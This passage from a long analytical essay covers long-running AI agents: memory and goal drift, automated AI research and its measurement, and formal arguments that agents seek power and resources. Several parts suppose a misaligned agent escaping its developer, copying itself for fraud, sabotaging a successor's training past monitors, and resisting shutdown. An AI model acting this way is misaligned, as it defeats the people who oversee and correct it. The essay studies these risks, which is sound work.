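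Notes of this kind let an agent learn on the job, doing better on later tasks because of earlier ones. But they can hold only what the model can put into words, and much of what an employee learns in a year is hard to write down. The alternative is to keep training the model, which risks erasing old skills as it learns new ones. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts erased much less of its earlier ability than training it on worked examples, at equal performance on the new task. An agent that had escaped its developer would need its own weights and considerable computing power to continue its training, but only storage to keep notes.

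### Changing plans and dividing the work

Over a year, many of an agent's plans turn out to be wrong, and it has to recognise and drop them. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a recent test in which METR compared people and agents at speeding up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. Most ideas for this problem fail, and two of the most active volunteers said they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. METR let each of six models spend up to $10,000. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 proved to be random noise, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that agents gave better value than people only up to budgets of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. Beyond that, further spending on people produced more progress. On this one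 hard problem, the agents ran out of productive ideas sooner than the volunteers did.

An agent that can copy itself might try to finish a year's work in weeks by dividing it among the copies. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim, Ken Gu and colleagues, tested this idea across 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On a financial analysis task that split easily into parts, a team under a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Errors also spread further in teams where no one checked the members' results. This agrees with METR's definition of a long task as one that cannot easily be divided. Copies would help an agent commit a thousand small frauds far more than they would help it complete one difficult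 year-long project, though they could perhaps help with the project by checking one another's work.

### Keeping the goal

Experiments on goal persistence have so far covered short periods. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues put agents in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. Each agent received an explicit goal in its instructions, then faced pressure from its environment to pursue a competing one. All the models drifted to some degree, though the best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. As the context grew longer, the models became more likely to continue the patterns of behaviour it contained, and this tendency correlated with drift.

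*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) used the same trading simulation and found that newer models resist direct pressure better. But when a strong model was given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, it often continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. This matters for an agent that works for years, because each new session starts from the records of earlier ones, possibly written by an older model or a cheaper copy. If the agent misstates its aim in its notes, it may treat the misstatement as its instructions in the next session.

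These studies establish little about persistence over months, because a hundred thousand tokens would fill only a tenth of a million-token window. Drift could make an agent safer by wearing away a harmful aim, or more dangerous by turning a harmless assignment into something nobody asked for, and among thousands of copies it could do both. An aim trained into the weights would be present in every copy and survive the loss of any notes, whereas an aim that existed only in instructions and files would have to be copied accurately at each handover, where a person monitoring the agent could read or change it.

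## Autonomous research without human direction

In 2023 Anthropic suggested that a system able to automate scientific research entirely might belong above ASL-4. Over years, such a system would choose questions, design and carry out studies, judge the results and decide what to do next, rather than only run experiments that scientists requested. It would also have to obtain instruments, materials and money. People can check some of this work in seconds, but a field may need a decade to judge other parts of it.

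### The stages of research and the cost of checking them

| Stage | What would show that it went well | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | The answer proves useful to other researchers | High, often after years |
| Designing a study | Experts find no serious flaw, and later studies agree | Moderate to high |
| Carrying it out | The code runs, and a repeat gives the same numbers | Low on a computer, higher in a laboratory |
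| Judging the result | A proof checker or test score in a few fields, expert opinion in most | Low in parts of mathematics and programming, high elsewhere |
| Deciding what to do next | A comparison with the path not taken | High, since usually nobody tries the other path |
| Obtaining instruments, materials and funds | The equipment arrives and the money lasts | Low |

The resources needed for checking matter because reinforcement learning depends on a check that developers can repeat many thousands of times. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore expect AI to help most where verifying results takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with redesigning a model's architecture, where verification takes more.

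Reproducing published work is one of the tasks that are easy to check, and models have mastered it quickly. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, a model receives a paper's code and data and must reproduce its results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

Even people find it hard to judge new research. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company that submits many AI-written papers can therefore expect one or two acceptances by luck, and it need not disclose the rejections.

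Working scientists also use AI unevenly across the stages of research. Anthropic classified 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions, against 27.6% of researchers' working time, and writing made up 32%, against 16%. Data collection accounted for 11.5% of sessions, against 28.6% of working time, and forming ideas and hypotheses for 4.2%, against 7.1%. These figures reflect what scientists choose to hand over, which may differ from what the model could do, since a biologist, for example, may prefer to form her own hypotheses.

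### Agents given unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on the costly stages directly. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables have shifted away from what a model was built to handle. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on these questions, and they then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

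Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented graphics processors and web access. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, though most of the researchers polled beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Yet the authors rejected both papers without hesitation, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

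The problem was the agents' judgement. Their opening hypotheses resembled the researchers' own first ideas, but they tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned them when they saw no effect. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. Each left more than half of its usage budget unspent, despite being told to use it.

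Both agents could ask for criticism from a separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds, this copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the studies. A model may therefore be better at recognising weak research than at producing strong research. If so, developers could use its verdicts as a training reward, which would make one of the resource-intensive checks much easier to run. The experiment can't show whether the model has this ability, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have appeared equally accurate.

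Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, failed in much the same ways, so the result doesn't depend on one model. Developers have since released stronger models, but METR's November test of AI-designed evaluations had a similar result.

Other evidence suggests that models are getting better at research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of how well Claude and human researchers choose what to do in AI research. Claude models from 2025 won half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026. But choosing the better of several next steps is much easier than noticing, four days into a project, that the whole approach is wrong.

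### Measures of AI-led research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index rates tasks on a scale that Epoch AI devised, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

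Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AL5 system would have to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without people.

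Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, with its own models as raters. The models may overrate other models' work, and the records include only what somebody wrote down. The index also measures AI's share of the work, which can differ greatly from its share of the progress. If the remaining tasks decide whether a project succeeds, AI could lead most of the work and still add little on its own.

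OpenAI announced in the same month that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Moving from intern to researcher would therefore involve automating the first and hardest stage in the table.

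By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 workdays for every workday of its research staff. This counts all running time, including time spent on dead ends. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text the agents produced. This is weak evidence that people make the decisions, since an important decision may take one sentence, but OpenAI also says that people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

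Staff estimates of how much AI helps them are even less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it drew on a staff survey with a small sample and questionable framing. METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research itself.

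### When the loop sustains itself

AI systems that assist with AI research help produce better systems, which can then assist more. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but Cunningham and colleagues found the term too loose to test, because almost every technology contributes to its own improvement. They instead asked when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power.

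Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises when developers need less computation to train a model to a given level. They estimate that *A* rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 for training to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *Ȧ* is the amount by which *A* improves in a given period, so the growth rate of *A* is *Ȧ/A*. This rate can rise only if *Ȧ* grows proportionally faster than *A*. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore that a 1% rise in *A* leads to a rise of more than 1% in *Ȧ*.

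A rise in *A* affects later discoveries in two ways. It changes how hard the next idea is to find, and usually makes it harder, because researchers take the easy ideas first. It also makes models more capable, and these models then do more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two effects into one test:

(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

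They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. The third factor, estimated from models trained with different amounts of computation, is about 6.5. Progress would then sustain itself if the middle factor exceeded 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

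Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the 15% needed. Reaching 15% would have required about a ninefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate.

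All three factors are uncertain, and the second is rising. The calculation also leaves out revenue from better models, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They think estimating the product of the three factors and tracking it over time is arguably the most important measurement for judging whether it will happen.

The loop still matters if it falls short of the condition. Suppose extra staff and computing power alone would raise algorithmic efficiency by *x* per cent a year, and each gain leads to a further gain *L* times as large. The total is x(1 + L + L² + …), which equals x/(1 – L) when *L* is below 1. A 9% gain per point makes *L* about 0.56, which multiplies the pace by 2.3 once the effect has built up. An AI company could thus progress more than twice as fast as it would without the loop, and still slow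 down if its staff and computing power stopped growing.

### Evidence of a doubled pace

On November 5, 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Diario Popular, *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, 2026). It had worked with the company from August 12 to October 29, examining training data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, with a wide margin of error, and found that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

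This is consistent with a strong feedback loop that does not yet sustain itself. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, and fully autonomous contributions mattered little, though METR saw signs that this might change soon. A company may also get a one-time speedup by giving more of its computing power to research agents. Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research computing spent on internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but no company can sustain that growth for long.

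METR's estimate is close to the doubling that Anthropic's policy counts as a dramatic acceleration. However, METR warned that its index favours easily checked tasks and may overstate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The policy also requires a doubling of the fastest pace seen without much help from AI, so a slow baseline would make it less likely that the threshold has been crossed.

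Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but defended the redactions, saying the details could show other companies how to go faster. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

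Forecasts differ. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In May 2026, Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast was only about that ability, and a shortage of computing power could still slow progress at a company that had such a system.

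### Research as a route to the missing abilities

An agent that could keep operating for years despite human efforts to stop it would need abilities that current agents lack, such as noticing its own failures and learning on the job. Human researchers are already working on both. Automated research matters to ASL-5 partly because it could make these abilities arrive sooner and closer together, leaving developers less time in between to build safeguards.

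*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how abrupt the change might be. The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run a model of given ability was falling about tenfold. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If AI and human research effort were equal at the start of a year, their total would be about 13 times as large by the end. The essay concludes that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade.

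The calculation assumes that AI can replace researchers at every stage, including those where agents failed Kirgis and colleagues' test. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely, in the near term, to speed up only in narrow abilities. Research agents would keep improving at tasks with a clear score, while models improved slowly at the messier tasks that much of the economy depends on. An agent trying to survive on its own would need many of those messier skills, including dealing with people, so a narrow acceleration might produce an agent that programs extremely well but is still easy to catch.

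Progress by narrow systems could also spill over into more general abilities. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while trying to raise a benchmark score, discovers an algorithm for learning from very few examples and updating a model's weights while it is in use. This would let agents learn on the job, and the lack of that ability is one of the largest gaps between today's agents and one that could work alone for years.

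AI systems that do research also help build their successors. Raj reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Agents doing this work can write training code, prepare data and run the tests meant to reveal a model's flaws. A misaligned agent among them would have the opportunity for sabotage that Anthropic's policy describes, and could use it to pass its aims on to the next model.

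An automated monitor checks all of these agents' actions, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a person. Anthropic therefore relies on AI to supervise AI almost everywhere. This arrangement might still catch crude sabotage, and shaping a successor's aims without leaving a trace would be a difficult research problem. An agent would have no score to measure its progress and no second attempt if it were discovered, and today's agents do worst at problems of that kind.

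In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed in November that legislation include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", though he considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. OpenAI has written that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Its experience suggests that limiting one model may do little to slow research overall. When it restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power given to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week, but growth in other experiments offset about 85% of the drop.

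### Laboratories and slow experiments

Speeding up part of a job helps less and less as the rest takes up more of the total time. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, making a share *p* of the work *s* times faster makes the whole job 1/((1 – p) + p/s) times faster. If AI did 90% of a project a hundred times faster and the other 10% took as long as before, the whole project would go about nine times faster. The Decoder reported that this had already happened with programming at Anthropic, where human code review became the new bottleneck.

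Much scientific research depends on physical processes that take time, such as growing cells or following patients in a drug trial. If data collection takes 28.6% of researchers' time and AI made only the rest of their work instantaneous, research would go 3.5 times faster, well short of the tenfold speedup needed for a century of progress in a decade. The 28.6% figure is an average across fields and measures working hours, so it is only a rough guide. AI might also reduce the number of experiments needed by planning them better or replacing some with simulations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that progress would be slower in particle physics and drug development than in mathematics or computer science.

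These delays would protect people least in AI research, where experiments run on computers but are still expensive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in very large training runs, so they may be of little use to anyone without enough chips. To keep improving itself, an agent cut off from its developer's data centres would need money and computing power for experiments long before it needed a laboratory.

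## Why resources help with almost any long-term goal

Money and computing power would help an agent with almost any ambitious aim, not only with improving itself. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same instrumental goals, including resources. If the thesis is right, people can predict part of what an agent will do without knowing its final goals.

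Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully unless they are carefully designed. He thought that even a chess-playing robot, without special precautions, would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called these tendencies "drives", by which he meant tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them.

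In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its present name. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, but most do it because failing to would interfere with nearly everything else they want. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: survival, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology, and resources.

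Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent system might care only about calculating the digits of pi. It would bear people no ill will, but it would have a reason to take their computers, so that it could calculate more digits, and to stop them from switching it off.

### The argument in six premises

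The case for expecting an agent to gather resources can be set out as follows:

1. The agent has a final goal that depends on what happens well into the future.
2. For most such goals, more resources make possible plans that achieve more, or are likelier to succeed, than any plan the agent could otherwise carry out.
3. The agent chooses actions for their effect on its goal, and is capable enough to see what resources would make possible.
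4. Judged by that goal, getting more resources costs less than they would add.
5. This remains true however much the agent already has.
6. The agent can take resources without the consent of the people who hold or need them, and neither its goal nor the prospect of resistance gives it enough reason to hold back.

Premises 1 and 2 support only the claim that resources help with most long-term goals. Adding premises 3 and 4 supports the claim that a rational agent would therefore seek resources. All six premises are needed to conclude that the agent would seek them without limit and against other people's wishes.

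In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) draws nearly the same distinctions and complains that many writers defend the usefulness of power and then treat the rest as settled. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent can have several goals, and some may rule out actions that would serve the others.

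The unlimited version of the argument also originally applied under narrower conditions than many later summaries suggest. Bostrom applied it to a "singleton", a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals, which could turn matter and energy into almost anything it wanted. Even if such an agent cared only about one small region of space, it could use resources from elsewhere to plan better and build stronger defences. He accepted that gathering more resources might not be worth the effort for agents without easy ways to acquire or use them. The same might be true for agents competing with equals, since a late starter could find everything already taken. An AI system renting servers with a stolen credit card is closer to these weaker agents than to a singleton.

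### Regions the agent does not care about

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares turned part of this argument into mathematics. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has sent there. Its actions may use resources up or produce more. At the end the agent scores each region and adds up the scores:

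U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

The agent picks the feasible plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there.

Suppose that people live in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and that the region offers a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that returns at least the resources put in and at some point yields extra. An example is making solar panels, which takes energy that the panels later return. If the extra resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere, then every optimal plan includes harvesting resources from the people's region. Any plan that harvests nothing there scores lower in the other regions than the best plan that does, and it gains nothing in the people's region to make up for this, because the agent is indifferent to what happens there.

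A little concern for people does not change the result. Let Δ be the largest difference the state of the people's region can make to the agent's total. The agent still harvests if the resources would add more than Δ elsewhere. For example, if the worst it could do to that region lowers its total by 5 points and the resources add 6, it goes ahead. Thorstad names two ways an agent could be misaligned badly enough to fit this description. Under "catastrophic underweighting", it gives far too little weight to harm to people, which makes Δ small. Under "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so highly that the gains available to it outweigh even a large Δ.

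Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy universe in which every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with enough 0s, the agent burns every bit in the region it does not care about, except perhaps one. In a region it does care about, it turns some bits into 1s and burns the others, which would suit the inhabitants only if they also wanted 1s.

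This is stronger support for the claim that agents will pursue resources than for the claim that they will take them by force. "Harvesting" covers any action that yields resources, including trade, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the agent to trade whenever trade yields more than force. Premise 5 is also built into the toy universe, because there are always more 0s to turn into 1s. If every bit the agent cared about were already a 1, it would gain nothing by burning the other bits.

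Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that abundant resources elsewhere in the universe would give a powerful agent no reason to leave any behind, contrary to critics who had argued that this abundance would lead such an agent to leave people alone. A square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, so the critics would have to show that collecting it uses more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their agent is a perfect maximiser outside the world it acts on, which no real system is.

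### POWER and the symmetry argument

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues looked for a result that did not depend on what the agent wants. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward in each. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. They fixed the map of states and asked which actions would be optimal as the rewards varied.

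They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measured it by how well an agent could do from a given state on average, over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 – γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) – R(s)]

Here V* is the total discounted reward that the best plan earns from state *s*. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over reward functions, and the factor in front converts a total over all future steps into an average per step.

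Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the agent has been shut down, it stays in one state forever, and its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. If it can choose between two final states, it takes the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With three final states its POWER is 3/4, and with *n* it is n/(n + 1).

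An option adds to an agent's power only if the agent can find it. Turner and colleagues observe that some choice of numbers would win the lottery, but nobody would say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. They describe an environment with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by picking one particular action from an astronomically large number. POWER at the start is 1/2 for an agent acting at random, 3/4 for one that knows how to reach three of the final states, and 5/6 for one that knows how to reach all five. The better informed agent also prefers a different first move, towards the two states that are hard to find. Money and computing power would similarly be worth more to an agent that knew how to use them.

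POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average, and someone could choose them to make shutdown look like the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues address this with a symmetry argument. If a reward function makes shutdown the best final state, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some final state that the agent can reach only by staying on gives a new function under which staying on is best. Each function that favours shutdown has its own partner, so for any initial set of rewards, at least as many reorderings favour staying on as favour shutdown.

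The main theorem extends this to sets of long-run outcomes, for agents that maximise average reward without discounting the future. If one set contains a relabelled copy of another, an optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set for most reward functions. "Most" means at least half of the reorderings of any reward function, leaving ties aside. In Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost on the left can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by going elsewhere, but only one by dying. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

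The theorem assumes an agent that behaves optimally in a finite, fully observable world. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents who care about the distant future would accumulate resources at others' expense. They say that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power from others, and that they have not proved that superintelligent systems would seek power.

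More POWER does not always make an action better. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes an example where seeking power is not convergently instrumental. Going north leads to a choice of three final states, and going north-east leads to a choice of two of those three. North has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is the optimal move for only a third of reward functions. For the rest, the best state is one that both routes reach, and going north takes longer to get there.

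### An example with three options and a delay

Gathering resources takes time, and a simple example shows how much this delay matters. An agent can enter final state A at once, which stands for acting with the resources it already has. Or it can first take one unrewarded step, which stands for gathering resources, and then enter any one of three other final states. The rewards of all four final states are drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the agent knows them when it chooses. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by *g*.

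Let *a* be the reward in A, and *m* the largest of the other three. The detour is better if g × m is greater than *a*. Because *a* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below g × m is simply g × m. Averaging over the possible values of *m* gives

P(detour is best) = g × E[m]

All three rewards fall below a given value *x* with probability x³, so *m* exceeds *x* with probability 1 – x³. Adding this up over all values of *x* from 0 to 1 gives E[m] = 1 – 1/4 = 3/4. Therefore

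P(detour is best) = 0.75g

The detour is best for 37.5% of agents with goals drawn in this way when g = 0.5, for half when g = 2/3, and for about 74% when g = 0.99. POWER is 3/4 at the end of the detour and 1/2 in state A at every one of these values, so we cannot tell from POWER alone whether an impatient agent would take the detour.

If the detour takes *k* steps and opens *n* options, the same reasoning gives a probability of gᵏ × n/(n + 1). Suppose each step is a day, the agent must spend a year building up money and computing power before it can use them, and doing so opens three options.

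| Discount factor per day | Weight given to a reward one year away | Chance that accumulating first is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.999 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.9999 | 96% | 72% |

For an agent with a daily discount factor of 0.99, the chance that a year of saving is worthwhile is at most 2.6%, even if saving opens a million options. The argument therefore depends as much on the agent's planning horizon as on the usefulness of resources. The risk of being caught has the same effect as impatience. If each day of accumulation carries a 1% chance that people will shut the agent down and leave it with nothing, an otherwise perfectly patient agent behaves as if its daily discount factor were 0.99.

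Discounting the future makes an agent less likely to start a long project, but Bostrom thinks that even an agent that discounts steeply would not stop expanding at some later point. The resources it could gain in the far future are worth almost nothing to it today, but the cost of obtaining them then is discounted by the same factor. If the next investment is worthwhile now, a similar one will be worthwhile when its time comes.

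### Agents that do not optimise

No real agent behaves optimally, so a theorem about optimal agents might not apply to any of them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making procedure with an adjustable setting, such as the goal somebody gives it, is "retargetable" from outcome A to outcome B if changing the setting in a systematic way moves its choice from A to B.

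One of their examples is a procedure that takes a whole number from 1 to 6 as its setting and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number changes the choice from A to B, so the procedure is retargetable, and five of its six settings lead to B. This procedure has no goals and makes no plans. Their counterexample is a "stubborn" procedure that chooses A whatever its setting.

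They show that a retargetable procedure, under most settings, picks something from the larger set of outcomes. An agent that is still running can bring about more outcomes than one that has been shut down, so under most settings the procedure keeps it running. Premise 3 of the resource argument can therefore assume less than it seems to. The agent need not be perfectly rational, as long as different goals would lead it to different outcomes.

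The result could also apply to training if the developer's choice of data and rewards is treated as the setting and the finished agent's behaviour as the outcome. A training process that can produce agents with almost any goal would then produce power-seeking agents under most settings. But "most" again counts every setting equally, and developers do not choose settings at random.

### Goals that resources do not serve

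Some goals give an agent no reason to accumulate resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions AI systems whose goal is to use as few resources as possible or to be as unintelligent as possible. Few developers would want to build either. Goals with a deadline are more realistic. An agent that must answer a question within a minute, and has no goals after that, cannot benefit from spending a year accumulating resources.

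Bostrom argues that even a goal that can be fully achieved may not limit how many resources an agent gathers. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made 32 good ones. If gathering extra resources has no downside and the agent has no better use for its time, it will gather more to keep checking its work.

This argument depends heavily on the condition that the agent faces no penalty for using resources. Suppose the agent starts out 99% certain of success, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09, and so on. If the agent counts each check as a loss of even a millionth of the whole goal's value, it stops after the fourth. A small penalty for effort or side effects would therefore be enough to stop this kind of runaway behavior, provided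 that the agent's goals really include that penalty.

A developer might instead build an agent that accepts any plan that meets a set standard, without looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt this would be safe, because one sure way to meet the standard is to build a second, powerful agent that does look for the best plan.

These exceptions limit the claim that resources are useful, but they don't refute it. Most jobs people give AI systems today, such as fixing a bug, have an end, but a job worth delegating for years, such as running a business to maximize profit, usually has no point at which more money would stop helping.

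### Disputes over what random goals imply

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random, but he reaches a different result. He finds that rational agents would tend to make choices that leave less to chance and to preserve their present desires. But he does not think such an agent's choices are more likely than not to promote its survival, improve its reasoning or gain it resources. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering humanity could close options as well as open them, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

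Defenders of instrumental convergence reply that resources are useful because of the later choices they make possible. A model can test this claim only if it includes an action that puts the agent in a better position to choose later. The three-option example includes one, and patient agents usually take it. But the example assumes that the detour leads to three new options and that going straight to A gives up all of them. Whether gathering or seizing money opens more possibilities than it closes depends on the situation, and averaging over goals cannot determine the answer.

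Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He objects that earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's rewards or surroundings, for example that the universe is divided into regions. He models an agent that faces a branching tree of choices and chance events and maximises the expected value of the final outcome. He draws its goals at random in a way that favours no outcome in advance and rules out no set of preferences. He concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim may not predict much.

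An agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give it. Suppose an agent can have either a large sum of money or control of a large computing cluster. It may prefer the money if it wants to influence an election, or the cluster if it wants to run simulations, so nobody can say which gives it more power without knowing its goal. Tarsney proves that no convergent instrumental goal, including power, can rank every pair of options.

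Instrumental convergence is a poor guide to most everyday decisions, but it is a better guide when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which is the situation people worry about most. If one option would let the agent bring about any outcome, that option is at least as good as every alternative for every possible goal, because the agent could use it to obtain whatever the alternative offered.

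The agent's chance of success has to be substantial, though. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1, a failed attempt at total power is worth 0, and its present prospects are equally likely to be worth anything in between. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* is then worthwhile for a fraction *p* of goals. With a 10% chance of success, the agent would do better not to try for nine out of ten goals.

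### From possible goals to actual agents

Thorstad makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem, including that it addresses the wrong premise. In the usual argument for catastrophe, resistance to shutdown explains why people could not stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try. POWER in the technical sense is just as useful to an agent that wants to save the whales, so a tendency to seek it does not show whether an agent would cause harm unless its goal is also specified. This is a fair reading of what Turner and colleagues proved. They only conjectured the step from keeping options open to taking other people's resources.

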